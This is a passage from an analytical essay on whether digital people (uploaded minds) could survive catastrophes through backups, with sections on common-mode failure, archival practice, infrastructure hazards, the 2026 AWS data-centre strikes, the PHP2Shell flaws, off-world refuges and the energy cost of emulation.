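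The beta factor, the share of a copy's risk that comes from causes common to all copies, also limits how much extra copies can reduce the total risk. If it is 10 per cent, they can reduce the risk at most tenfold, and if it is 1 per cent, at most a hundredfold. These values are for industrial equipment, and nobody has measured a beta factor for digital people. Copies that run the same software on the same kind of hardware would share a design, which is one of the conditions that raise the beta factor.

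Observers could not infer c from how often two copies fail together, either. Lagos and Ávila describe two standard models that can give exactly the same chance that any two components fail together. In one, shocks are frequent and each shock gives every component a 5 per cent chance of failing. In the other, components mostly fail on their own, but 5 per cent of each component's risk comes from a shock that destroys them all. With 30 components, the chance that a given shock in the first model destroys everything is less than one in 10^39, whereas the shared shock in the second model always does.

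Sandberg and Armstrong expect common-mode risks to dominate. Some would come from inside the scheme, such as a fault in the system that detects and replaces lost copies. They propose several independent management systems to guard against these, though those systems would need backups too. They have no remedy for causes from outside, and they accept that adding copies stops helping beyond a certain point. Their theorem therefore supports only part of Smart's claim that redundant storage would make existential risks negligible. It shows that the risk of all the copies happening to fail separately at the same time becomes negligible. The first premise amounts to a claim that c is small, and c depends on what the copies have in common, such as a power supply, a program or an enemy.

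### Being many and being smart

In *Survival Strategies* (2008), Eubanks reached a similar result four years before Sandberg and Armstrong. Eubanks imagines data stored on one hard drive, with another drive added every year and every failed drive replaced. Even if each drive has a 50 per cent chance of failing in any year, the data have a 28.9 per cent chance of lasting for ever. But if there is also a constant yearly chance ε that all the drives are destroyed at once, for instance by a giant comet hitting the planet, the chance of the data lasting n years is at most (1 − ε)^n, which tends to zero as n grows, however many drives there are.

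The copies have a chance of surviving indefinitely only if c keeps falling fast enough that its yearly values add up to a finite total. If c starts at 1 per cent a year and halves every century, the total is 2, and the chance of never suffering a common-mode failure is about 13 per cent. If c stays at 1 per cent, that chance is zero. For c to keep falling, either the copies must keep moving further apart, so that fewer dangers can reach them all, or somebody must keep removing those dangers.

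Eubanks describes two strategies that roughly match these options. One is to be many, as living things are, with varied copies in different surroundings. The other is to be smart, like a single system that predicts and avoids dangers.

Variety among copies matters as much as their number. In a game that Eubanks devised, each turn may reward or kill anyone who takes part, and players can sit a turn out. Suppose that odd-numbered turns look safe but turn 999 is deadly. All the players who have learned to take part on odd turns die together, however many of them there are. The survivors are players with other habits who happened to sit that turn out, and their descendants take over. A million recent copies of one digital person would tend to make the same mistake at the same time, so copying without variation does little to make the copies' risks independent.

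A smart system can reduce c, for example by seeing the comet in time to deflect it. But it has no second chance if it predicts wrongly, and Eubanks thinks it may also endanger itself, since a system that can rewrite its own rules might remove the one that makes it try to survive. Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop. Eubanks applies this to self-modifying systems and infers that no general test can show which of them will destroy themselves. This doesn't rule out proving that a particular system is safe. Eubanks concludes that being smart and being many can both work, but that being many is more robust.

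A civilisation of digital people could try both. But Eubanks counts a civilisation as a single system if it is organised as one, and billions of digital people on one network, under one government, might be closer to that than to a species spread over many habitats.

### How many copies archivists keep

Libraries and archives face a smaller version of this problem because they want to keep files for a century or longer. The National Digital Stewardship Alliance's widely used guidelines, *Levels of Digital Preservation* (2026), start with two complete copies in separate locations, then increase the number to three, and then include at least one copy in a region that faces a different kind of disaster. LOCKSS, a preservation programme for libraries, recommends four or more copies. Altman and Landau's simulations support keeping five to seven.

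None of these numbers is large because, under the common-mode formula, a few copies provide nearly all the protection that number alone can. Beyond that, the advice is mostly to make the copies different from one another. LOCKSS warns that one bug or malicious insider can damage every copy if the same software system manages them all, and that copies held by one organisation depend on its money and continued interest. Wheatley (2022), in *A Risk Driven Approach to Bitstream Preservation*, calls "three" a crude answer to how many copies to keep, because three copies in one building offer little protection against a fire.

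Copies kept in different places can still fail from the same cause. Wheatley recounts that in 2024 the Australian fund manager UniSuper lost both of the copies it kept with Google Cloud, and recovered most of its data from a third copy with another provider. Baker and colleagues describe a New York data centre destroyed in the attacks of 11 September 2001. Its backup across a river took over as planned, but chaos in the streets kept staff from reaching it, and eventually it could not keep running without them.

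When a copy fails, archivists can also rely on a working outside world to supply a new server, but the survivors of a global catastrophe might not be able to. Altman and Landau found that their best strategies could withstand major recessions and minor wars, but they did not simulate the loss of every server at once.

No one can calculate exactly how many copies are enough. David Rosenthal and colleagues warned in *Requirements for Digital Preservation Systems* that even small correlations between failures can make estimates of reliability "wildly optimistic". In *Keeping Bits Safe*, Rosenthal gives the example of a storage system that its manufacturer, Sun, claimed would run for an average of 2.4 million years before losing data. No experiment could have tested this. The figure came from a model, and Rosenthal points out that such models usually assume independent failures and faultless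 software. An average can also hide early failures. If three systems in ten lost data in their first year, three lasted 4.8 million years and four lasted 2.4 million, the average would be almost exactly what Sun claimed.

Estimating c for a population of digital people would be harder still, because a common-mode failure would leave nobody to record it. Even a long run without one would be weak evidence that c is low. If c were 1 per cent a year, the population would still have a 60 per cent chance of getting through the first 50 years.

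## What a population living on computers needs to survive

Digital people would depend on power stations, cooling plants and chip factories instead of harvests. The second premise of the argument from backups is that after a catastrophe the survivors' hardware still runs and someone can keep it running.

### Stored, running and self-sustaining

A digital person can survive in three senses. Their file may still exist. They may be running, and so thinking and feeling. Or they may belong to a society that can repair its computers and build new ones.

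A digital person stored as a file needs very little to survive. A disk, tape or etched glass in a deep mine could outlast most disasters on the surface. But a stored person cannot do anything, and the file is useless without the emulation program and a machine to run it on.

Digital people need constant electricity and cooling while they are running. A power cut only pauses them, which does them no harm if somebody later restores the power. Most data centres keep diesel generators for power cuts, usually with enough fuel for a few days. A nuclear power station can run for a year or two between refuellings, but then someone has to deliver new fuel, which requires a mine and an enrichment plant that also survived the catastrophe.

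The machines wear out as well. If a tenth of a population's computers failed each year and nobody could make more, half would be gone in under seven years. A population that started with a million computers would be down to its last one after about 131 years. Starting with ten million would add only about 22 years. Spares kept unused in dry storage would age more slowly, which would lengthen the decline but not stop it.

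To last, the population has to build. If µ is the share of computers that fail each year, and β is the number of new ones built each year for every computer in use, the stock changes by

N(t+1) = (1 − µ + β) × N(t)

The stock holds steady or grows only if β is at least µ. If β is zero, the population is using up the stock it started with, however many copies it has made of itself. The same condition applies to the robots that swap the parts, the factories that build the robots, and the power stations that supply the factories.

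Chips are probably the hardest part to replace. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's most advanced chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, sells all the machines that print their finest patterns. Each machine contains parts from thousands of suppliers. Automated carriers already move silicon wafers around the factories, but people install, adjust and repair the equipment. Supply is tight even in a working world economy. In *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026), the head of a firm that works with Amazon's cloud business says people don't realise how scarce computing capacity is.

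Digital people could run slowly, which would be a large advantage because they could make do with cruder chips than today's best, from simpler factories with fewer suppliers. A society that thought at a hundredth of human speed would still be alive, but it would be slow to notice a danger such as a fire, so some of its members would have to run faster than the rest.

### Who would restart the stored

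If a catastrophe stops every running mind and leaves only files, someone else has to restart the minds, and biological survivors are the obvious candidates. In the worst catastrophe that the researcher Luisa Rodriguez describes in 80,000 Hours' collection of podcast interviews, *Rebuilding after apocalypse* (2025), nuclear war and biological weapons together kill 99.99 per cent of people and leave about 800,000. She now thinks it is "pretty implausible" that a nuclear winter would cause human extinction, because it is hard to describe how that would happen.

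Suppose she is right, and the descendants of those 800,000 people eventually rebuild power stations and computers and load the archive. The stored people would live again, which would matter a great deal to them. But humanity would have recovered before anyone used the archive, so it would have done nothing to reduce the risk of extinction. To reduce that risk, an archive has to work even if the biological survivors die out or never rebuild their industry, which means it has to start without human engineers.

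Knowledge is a partial exception. Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a book about rebuilding from scratch, asks in the same collection what a person who woke up to find civilisation gone would know how to make or do. If the survivors had one working computer and some electricity, an archive containing ten thousand experienced engineers would give them people to learn from, which would make recovery faster and more likely. A library of printed manuals would give some of the same help without a computer.

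If no people are left to restart it, the archive needs a machine that can wait, detect that conditions have improved, start its own power supply, load a first crew and give them robot bodies to work with. Nobody has built such a system. It would have to start, perhaps after decades idle, in conditions it had never been tested in, and then build everything else the population needs.

### Hazard by hazard

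Having no body helps more in some catastrophes than in others. The table assumes that digital people live mostly on Earth, in data centres like today's.

| Hazard | What digital people escape | What they still depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear blast | Radiation sickness and hunger afterwards | Sites away from targets, and power, parts and labour from a country at war |
| Electromagnetic pulse | Almost nothing, since the pulse does little to bodies | Shielded electronics, spare transformers, new chips |
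| Nuclear winter | Famine | Power that does not come from sunlight, and robots or well-fed workers |
| Extreme warming | Heatstroke and failed harvests | Cooling, water, sites safe from floods, and trade in chips and parts |
| Pandemic | Infection | Technicians, power-station crews and chip workers, or robots that replace them |
| Solar storm | Almost nothing | Transformers, and enough warning to disconnect |
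| Asteroid | Famine under darkened skies | Sites far from the impact, power without sunlight, surviving factories |

A pandemic is the best case for digital people, because a virus cannot infect them and does not damage buildings. In one of Rodriguez's scenarios, half of humanity dies but infrastructure is undamaged. A large data centre can run with a few dozen technicians at a time, but it also relies on people who run power stations, drive trucks and make spare parts. In a severe pandemic, many of them would be dead or hiding at home. A plague that killed every human being might leave the digital population unharmed if robots did all of this work, but would end it within years if people did.

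Nuclear winter and a large asteroid strike would both kill mainly through hunger, because smoke or dust would darken the sky. In another scenario, Rodriguez assumes that war and famine together kill 90 per cent of people and that the cold and dark last five to ten years. Digital people would have an advantage over biological humans because they would need no food, and the cold air would make their computers easier to cool. Solar panels would produce much less power, so digital people would want nuclear, geothermal or stored energy. Their advantage would last only if they controlled enough machinery to get through those years without the workers who had died.

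Digital people would be more vulnerable than biological humans to the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear weapon. A weapon that explodes high above the atmosphere sends a burst of radio energy over a very wide area but does little direct harm to biological humans below. The fast part of the pulse lasts less than a millionth of a second and can damage electronics. The slow part lasts for minutes, drives currents through long power lines and can overheat the transformers that connect them. In 1962, an American test 400 kilometres above the Pacific put out a few hundred street lights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away.

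Experts disagree about what a nuclear electromagnetic pulse would do to a modern country. A commission appointed by the US Congress warned that a single pulse could cut off power over much of the United States for months or years. In 2019, the electricity industry's own research institute concluded that a blackout across several states was more likely, with damage to only a few large transformers. It expected the recovery to be like that from other big blackouts, as long as utilities had shielded their control equipment. The commission's supporters thought this far too optimistic. A full test isn't possible without exploding a nuclear weapon over a working grid.

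Stored copies of digital people are easier to protect from an electromagnetic pulse than running ones. A metal enclosure keeps out most of the pulse, and a disconnected tape has no long wires to pick it up. But the copies could survive without the computers needed to run them or the transformers needed to power those computers. Large transformers are made to order, and manufacturers often take two years or more to deliver one even in peacetime.

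A solar storm resembles the slow part of an electromagnetic pulse and threatens the same transformers. In 1989 a storm blacked out the Canadian province of Quebec for about nine hours. Storms come with some warning because the charged gas usually takes between most of a day and several days to arrive from the Sun. Digital people could use that time to save copies of themselves, disconnect from the grid and pause. A month-long national blackout would be a disaster for biological people, but a digital population that had prepared for one might not notice any time passing.

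Warming is slower than the other hazards, so data centres can move away from flooding coasts over decades. Cooling a building is also easier than cooling every field and worker in a hot country. The larger danger for digital people is that warming could make the world poorer and more violent, and stop chip production. Blast has these indirect effects all at once. It also destroys what it hits directly, and a war in 2026 showed that data centres can be targets.

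### Drone strikes on Amazon's data centres

Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, rents computers and storage to other organisations. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI. Iran was retaliating for an American and Israeli military campaign. RUSI describes the attack as the first use of physical force against public cloud infrastructure.

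AWS had designed its system to survive the loss of a building. It groups its data centres into regions and divides each region into at least three "availability zones", which are physically separate so that a fire or power failure in one should not affect the others. The zones in a region are all within 100 kilometres of one another (Fortune, 2026). These short distances let copies in different zones stay up to date almost instantly, but they also put every zone within reach of the same attack.

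Customers who wanted protection spread their systems across zones, assuming that no more than one would fail at a time. If each of three zones had an independent 1 per cent chance of a long failure in a given year, two or more would fail in the same year about once in 3,400 years. In the UAE region, two of the three failed at the same time. Christian (2026) reports in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* that the standard recovery plans did not work as a result, and that AWS's core storage, database and computing services were interrupted. Several large banks had serious outages, and Careem, a taxi and food app used across the Gulf, stopped working.

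Much of the harm came from fire, water, and the loss of power and cooling. AWS's first notice, quoted by 404 Media, mentioned only "objects" that struck one data centre and caused sparks and fire. The fire department cut off the power, including the generators, and AWS had to wait for permission to restore it. Two days after the attack, Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that AWS had confirmed the drone strikes and expected a prolonged recovery. Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* reported that one site lost 14 racks of servers, and that water from the fire-suppression system flooded equipment while cooling failed.

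An attacker can disable a data centre without reaching its servers. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, points out that cooling units, diesel generators and gas turbines stand in the open around a data centre, and quotes an analyst who says that knocking out some of the chillers can take a site fully offline. Backup generators protect against grid failure, but drones can hit them too.

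Pattanaik (2026), in *Amazon's Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*, describes another strike on the Bahrain operation, reported a day after Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened American companies. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, recounts that a second Bahrain zone failed in April, taking the whole region offline.

In September AWS announced that it could not recover data customers had kept only in its Bahrain region or only in one of its three UAE zones. It was still working on the other two UAE zones. According to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026), AWS said the damage in Bahrain exceeded what its services could withstand, even those that spread data across several zones.

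In a statement that Haranas quotes, AWS said most customers had restarted in other regions from backups or from data they could still copy. Careem moved its services to other regions overnight. This is good news for supporters of digital people, since copies on another continent worked as intended. An uploaded resident of Bahrain with a recent backup in Frankfurt would have lost perhaps a day of memory.

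But those recoveries relied on the world outside the Gulf being undamaged. Frankfurt had spare computers, working power and technicians with enough to eat. Repairs at the damaged sites went badly. More than six months after the first strikes, Amazon still could not say when either region would reopen, even though it had committed $220 billion to capital spending for 2026. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that Amazon told customers to move their data elsewhere, and that the UAE was considering underground data centres. A global war could leave every region as damaged as Bahrain, with no intact region to move data to.

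Some customers could not use distant backups. Christian explains that many banks, hospitals and government agencies in the Gulf must by law keep their data inside the country, so they had to wait for local repairs. Digital people might face similar laws. A government could forbid storing its citizens' files abroad, for example to protect their privacy or to keep them as taxpayers, and those citizens' survival would then depend on the national power grid.

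RUSI thinks it highly likely that Iran hit the UAE sites on purpose, to hurt the Gulf states, disrupt daily life and send a message to those who support American forces. Armies and civilians rent computers from the same companies, and an enemy usually cannot tell whose work a building contains. If digital people lived in the building, a strike would be a massacre, which might deter some attackers. Others might see a small, fragile and easily located target that held an enemy's whole population.

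### One flaw under most of the web

Keeping copies far apart does not protect them from an error they all share. In October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by about 70 per cent of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell. Under the right conditions, an attacker could use either to run commands on somebody else's server. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) traces both to memory management and error handling, which almost every request to a PHP site uses.

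The first flaw arose, roughly, from how PHP handled its limit on the memory a request may use. If a request hit the limit at the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-finished data behind and later treat them as complete, which an attacker could exploit. On one common type of server, the attack worked with default settings, before any of the website's own code had run. On another type, the known attacks relied on the code of particular applications. Differences in setup therefore gave some sites partial protection, much as varied habits protected some of the players in Eubanks's game.

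A developer had noticed the first signs of the problem in 2024, but no one then knew how to exploit it. The proposed repairs would have broken existing websites or required outside programmers to change many add-ons. The security team worked by consensus and could not agree, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure" of the team's decision process and resources. On 11 August 2026, the security firm Calif and the AI company OpenAI each reported an attack with the same root cause. Hostile researchers with similar tools could have found it too.

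The people fixing the flaws first shared the repairs privately with large web hosts. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026) reports that news leaked two days before the planned release, forcing early publication, and that some sites shut down as a precaution. The feared wave of mass break-ins didn't follow. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, credits this partly to the private preparations and partly to luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit.

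The flaws still caused damage. Amazon found that some attackers had used them before the public release. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reports that hackers linked to China compromised 24 firewalls and breached a network connected to the US government. On 19 November the maintainers patched seven more critical flaws, including one left over from an incomplete October fix, according to *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026). By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security profession had overreacted.

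Digital people would depend on an emulation program as many websites depend on PHP. Billions of them, with different jobs, friends and characters, might all run on the same few million lines of code, and a flaw in how that code handles memory would affect them all. Shared code also means that one repair can protect everyone, as the PHP repair largely did in October. But a website can go down for an hour while its owner installs an update. For digital people, an update would change the program that produces their thoughts, so they would have good reason to debate it for longer than the PHP team did.

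Running several independently written emulation programs would lower the risk that a single software flaw harms everyone. It would also multiply the cost of building and testing them, and a person copied from one program to another would need some assurance that they would remain the same person. Sandberg and Bostrom's standard, that a model's errors should be smaller than the brain's own noise, could serve as a test. Backups kept offline would add protection because an attack over a network cannot alter a disconnected disk. But if a flaw had corrupted files for years before anyone noticed, backups made during that time would contain the corrupted files.

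### Copies beyond Earth

If everything on one planet can fail together, an obvious remedy is to spread to others. In Gizmodo's *How Humanity Could Last Forever*, the futurist George Dvorsky proposes "Distributed Humanity", in which groups of people leave Earth in different directions, even if they lose contact for good. He suggests that uploaded people could do this better. A civilisation might live on one supercomputer, with copies of that supercomputer scattered across the galaxy and beyond, and individuals could keep backups or travel as signals at the speed of light. He admits that this is highly speculative and that nobody knows whether digital life would be "safer or saner" than biological life.

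Uploaded astronauts would certainly be easier to keep alive than biological ones. Human settlers need protection from radiation and a closed system that recycles air, water and food for decades. Dvorsky recalls that the Soviet BIOS-3 experiment relied too heavily on outside supplies, and that Biosphere 2, a $200 million sealed habitat in the 1990s, had low oxygen, acidic water and quarrelling inhabitants. Instead of air, water and food, a computer on the Moon would need power through the two-week lunar night and a way to shed heat without air. It would still need shielding, since radiation damages chips as well as cells. Uploads could travel to a destination as a signal only after someone had delivered a receiver there at ordinary speed.

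The most modest version of the idea is an archive that stores data without running any of it. Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger propose burying information about humanity under the surface of the Moon, together with samples of human DNA, for a future civilisation to find. They regard it as a third line of defence if prevention and refuges both fail. A pattern of small craters or trenches would mark the spot, and the data could travel cheaply as extra cargo on landers already going there. The finders would first have to evolve on Earth. Turchin and Denkenberger think this would most likely take around 100 million years, about the time evolution might need to produce something like primates again from something like rodents.

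This plan meets only the first of the three conditions, that the data exist, and depends on strangers for the other two. They would have to notice the marker, work out how to read the data, understand what an emulation is (if the archive contained any) and want to wake the people inside. The archive might also reduce existential risk less than it seems to, because Bostrom's definition concerns intelligent life that began on Earth, and a new civilisation intelligent enough to dig up the archive would already qualify.

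Companies are starting to put data-centre computers in orbit. The start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying one of Nvidia's data-centre chips in November 2025, and Google announced plans that month for two test satellites by early 2027. In January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites that would work as data centres. Companies want to use the almost constant, cloudless sunlight in orbit and avoid planning disputes.

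These satellites would be poor refuges. Satellites in low orbit typically last about five years before they wear out or fall back to Earth, and their owners replace them from the ground instead of repairing them. In the formula for the stock of computers, µ is high and β is zero once launches stop. A low-orbit population cut off from Earth would therefore disappear sooner than one in a bunker with a good supply of spares.

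### When an outpost could make its own parts

An outpost can be permanently independent only if it can build every part it uses. Zach Weinersmith, who co-wrote a sceptical book on space settlement, says in 80,000 Hours' collection that a Mars settlement able to outlive Earth would need about a million people, and maybe far more. The lowest figure he and his co-author found was 100,000, from an analysis by Casey Handmer that assumed great advances in robots. Avoiding inbreeding is a smaller problem than running a modern economy, which needs people to practise a very large number of different skills.

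A settlement of digital people could carry the files of every specialist it might need and run each one only when there was work to do. If it needed four hundred welders, it could run four hundred copies of one welder. It would instead be short of robot bodies, mines, furnaces and chip factories, which it could not copy from a file.

An outpost might become independent in stages. Suppose it uses 1,000 tonnes of parts and materials a year and can make 99 per cent of them by weight. It has to import the other ten tonnes, so if it has stored 500 tonnes of these imports, it can survive for 50 years after the last ship. The imports would probably include chips, which are so light for their value that a 50-year stock is quite plausible. The outpost would have to learn to make its own chips before the stock ran out, and a population that could run slowly on crude chips would have a better chance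 of doing so.

No one can say when this might happen. Rodriguez suggested to Weinersmith that if AI became as capable as human scientists, companies could run millions of copies and have some work on space settlement. Weinersmith agreed that this might shorten the wait, but said AI had become too strange for him to predict even five years ahead. He added that any society with such machines on Mars would also have them on Earth. Robots that could build a chip factory from Martian rock could build one more easily in a granite tunnel in Norway, with air, water and abundant scrap metal outside. To save a small group of people, he recommends digging a shelter or building one under the sea.

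That advice applies even more strongly to digital people, who would need no sunlight or farmland underground. A buried, self-repairing settlement on Earth could withstand a pandemic, a nuclear winter, extreme warming and most asteroids. The remaining reasons to leave the planet are the rare disasters that would reach a deep tunnel, such as an impact large enough to melt the crust, and enemies who know where the tunnel is.

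Enemies could follow digital people into space, though. Weinersmith notes that an object moving at three kilometres a second hits with about the energy of its own weight in TNT. Anything in low orbit moves more than twice as fast, and because energy rises with the square of speed, each kilogram carries more than four times as much. If many countries and companies can move heavy cargo between planets, many of them can also crash it into a target. A nuclear war could also damage an orbital data centre that nobody targeted, since the 1962 test that put out the lights in Hawaii left a belt of radiation around the Earth that damaged several satellites.

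Software attacks would travel along the same links that carry digital people and their backups. A signal from Earth takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, so distance would not stop a malicious update. A hostile digital mind could travel the same way, and if it were intelligent enough to defeat the defences on Earth, it would probably think to look for the outposts.

An outpost could protect itself by cutting the link, but it would then receive no warnings or repairs. Dvorsky sees this as the main weakness of his own proposal and calls it "convergent risks": groups that have lost touch may develop along parallel lines and stumble on the same fatal technology, each without hearing what happened to the others. Copies of one population would be especially prone to this because they would start out alike. An outpost could avoid part of the dilemma by receiving messages but never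 running code from them. It could then learn, for example, that a flaw in the emulation program had killed Earth's population, but its own engineers would have to write the repair.

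## Whether digital people would slow climate change

Digital people would not need bunkers or spare planets to survive a catastrophe if they could prevent it. The second premise of the argument allows for prevention, and climate change looks like a promising case. A person made of software doesn't eat beef, heat a house or burn petrol, so a civilisation of digital people might emit much less carbon dioxide than ours.

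### Sandberg's green data centres

Sandberg argued for this in a short online essay, "Postbiological and green". His favourite long-term solution was a civilisation that had given up biology. People would upload, presumably when they were close to death, and then live in virtual reality, occasionally visiting the physical world by robot. He imagined them in cold data centres under the subtropical deserts, where humanity would look like "a forest of quiet semiconductor trees". New Nostradamus of the North, a blog hostile to the idea, quotes the essay at length.

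The essay is easy to confuse with a paper Sandberg co-wrote. Liao, Sandberg and Roache (2012) considered biomedical changes to living people in *Human engineering and climate change*, such as drugs to make meat unpleasant to eat. When critics attacked the paper online, Sandberg replied that its methods were "too weak, indirect and slow" to fix the climate on their own, and referred readers to his essay on uploading. The essay is probably a few years older than the paper, because it describes IBM's Roadrunner, a supercomputer from 2008, as a current machine.

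Its main calculation is a single division:

watts per mind = operations per second needed ÷ operations per second per watt

Sandberg assumed that one emulation needs between 10^22 and 10^25 operations per second. The Roadrunner supercomputer performed 376 million operations per second per watt, so one emulation would have used between 2.7 × 10^13 and 2.7 × 10^16 watts. All the sunlight reaching Earth is about 1.7 × 10^17 watts, enough for about 6,500 emulations at the low estimate and six at the high one.

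A study for DARPA, the American military's research agency, suggested that computers could reach 10^12 operations per second per watt. At that efficiency, one mind would need 10^10 to 10^13 watts. Sandberg described this as a dozen Hoover dams per mind, which is roughly right for the bottom of the range, but the top would take about 5,000.

Sandberg's optimism rested on quantum-dot cellular automata, an experimental kind of circuit that stores information in the positions of single electrons. He put its efficiency at 10^19 operations per second per watt and concluded that a mind would need 200 to 2,000 watts. But dividing his estimate of the brain's computing needs by that efficiency gives 1,000 to a million watts. A different efficiency can't explain the discrepancy, because the computing estimate spans a factor of 1,000 and the power estimate only a factor of 10. Sandberg therefore either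 switched to a smaller estimate of the brain's needs or made a mistake.

The difference matters for his comparison with farming. He pointed out that biological people get their energy wastefully, because crops capture only about 3 per cent of sunlight and people or livestock then lose most of that. He thought a digital person could live on a few square metres of solar panels. A panel in a sunny desert averages about 50 watts per square metre, so 200 watts takes four square metres and 1,000 watts takes 20. Either would use far less land than the roughly 6,000 square metres of cropland and pasture the world uses per person. But a million watts would take 20,000 square metres, more than three times the farmland it replaced.

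Physical limits leave little room to improve on 10^19 operations per second per watt. Erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 joules of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature, one watt can therefore power at most about 3.5 × 10^20 erasures per second. A computer doing 10^19 operations per second on one watt could erase only 35 bits per operation, and an ordinary multiplication of two 32-bit numbers discards about that many.

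Reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, could in principle use less energy. Gizmodo's *OK, But Will The Inevitable Robotapocalypse Be Green?* quotes Sandberg's estimate of 0.0002 watts per mind, which assumes one erasure per millisecond at every synapse and cooling with liquid nitrogen. This is a theoretical minimum that leaves out the energy needed to cool the machine and make the hardware, and nobody knows how to build such a machine.

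### The same calculation in 2026

The most efficient supercomputer on the June 2026 list from TOP500 (2026), KAIROS in Toulouse, performs 73 billion operations per second per watt, about 195 times as many as Roadrunner. AI chips are more efficient still because they use less precise arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) put the best of them at 2.1 trillion operations per second per watt. If the trend in its title has continued, the best chips now reach about 4 trillion.

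Sandberg's estimate of the brain's computing needs also now looks high. His *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016) replies to the physicist Lawrence Krauss, who had claimed that a computer with the capacity of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts. In it, Sandberg explains that he chose 10^22 to 10^25 "just to be on the safe side". Other researchers' estimates had a median of 10^18, and one early calculation from the brain's energy use gave 10^13 to 10^16.

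The table shows the result of the division for both sets of estimates. A gigawatt (GW) is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and a terawatt (TW) is a thousand gigawatts.

| Operations per second for one mind | Roadrunner, 2008 | KAIROS, 2026 | Best AI chips, late 2026 (on trend) | At 10^19 per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 27 MW | 136 kW | 2.5 kW | 0.001 W |
| 10^18 | 2.7 GW | 14 MW | 250 kW | 0.1 W |
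| 10^22 | 27 TW | 136 GW | 2.5 GW | 1 kW |
| 10^25 | 27,000 TW | 136 TW | 2.5 TW | 1 MW |

The average person now uses energy at a rate of about 2.4 kilowatts, including transport, heating and industry. A digital person running on 2026 AI chips would use the same amount if a mind needs 10^16 operations per second, a hundred times as much at 10^18, and a million times as much at 10^22. The world's power stations produce about 3.5 terawatts of electricity on average. If data centres used all of it, they could run 1.4 billion digital people at 10^16 operations per second, 14 million at 10^18, 1,400 at 10^22 and one at 10^25.

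These figures underestimate the energy digital people would use, since they assume that chips always work at their peak and leave out cooling, manufacture and any robots. The astrobiologist Caleb Scharf, quoted by Kanigan (2016), calculated that one upload would need the output of China's Three Gorges Dam, and that uploading all 7.3 billion people then alive would take about 800 times the sunlight reaching Earth. With the best 2026 chips and 10^22 operations per second each, uploading everyone would still take more than 100 times the sunlight reaching Earth.

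Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how much detail an emulation needs. Sandberg remarks that assuming a number of operations and working out the energy "will give you any answer you want". He compares two standard mathematical models of a nerve cell. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks the electric currents through the cell's membrane, takes about 1,200 operations to simulate a millisecond. A simpler model by Eugene Izhikevich takes 13. Running the first model at every synapse in the brain would take about 10^21 operations per second, which would draw about 240 megawatts on the best 2026 chips. Running the second once per neuron would take about 10^15 operations per second and draw about 300 watts. Nobody knows whether the simpler version would be the same person as the original, or a person at all.

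If the answer is 10^22, his green civilisation will not be possible until something like the quantum-dot computer exists. If their energy efficiency kept improving by 40 per cent a year, AI chips would reach 10^19 operations per second per watt in about 2070, but they may not be able to keep improving so close to the physical limit.

### Adding people or replacing them

Suppose the hardware becomes good enough for a digital person to run on one kilowatt. Total emissions still fall only if digital people take the place of biological ones, or of what biological ones consume. If there are D digital people, and biological consumption falls by the amount that B people would have used, then

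change in emissions = D × e_d − B × e_b

where e_d and e_b are the yearly emissions of one digital and one biological person.

The average person is responsible for about 6.6 tonnes of greenhouse gases a year. A digital person drawing one kilowatt all year from today's average power grid would cause about 4.1 tonnes. Every hundred digital people would therefore have to replace at least 62 biological people before emissions fell. With solar power, at perhaps 0.35 tonnes per kilowatt, that number falls to about five. But clean power would also cut the emissions of biological people, so each replacement would save less. The remaining saving would come mostly from farming emissions that clean electricity does not prevent, including those from cattle and the clearing of forests.

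Sandberg's own plan would replace hardly any living consumers with digital ones. If technicians scan people who are about to die, each upload adds a consumer to the world, because those people would soon have stopped consuming anyway. About 62 million people die each year. Uploading all of them at one kilowatt each would raise the world's electricity use by nearly 2 per cent in the first year and by the same amount again every year after that. At 250 kilowatts each, the first year's uploads would need more than four times the electricity the world now produces.

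For the biological population to shrink, healthy people would have to give up their bodies or have fewer children, and many might do neither. Ulrich, in *An Ecosystem for Emulated Minds*, expects some people to stay biological by choice and others because of cost or local law, and suggests that digital people could help maintain habitats for them. Interalia Magazine's *Cyborgs v ‘holdout humans’* compares such holdouts to the Amish, who live simply under the protection of a modern country. Protecting them would be humane, but as long as they farmed and kept cattle, their emissions would add to everyone else's.

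### Cheap copies and falling wages

Uploading the dying would at least add people slowly. Hanson, the economist who wrote *The Age of Em*, expects copying to add them much faster. Hanson (1994) imagines an uploaded contract lawyer who gets an offer to be copied. The copy would own nothing at first, but it would have all her skills and could start work at once. She might well agree if the copy can earn enough for a life she considers worth living, even if it has to borrow money for its hardware and repay it from wages.

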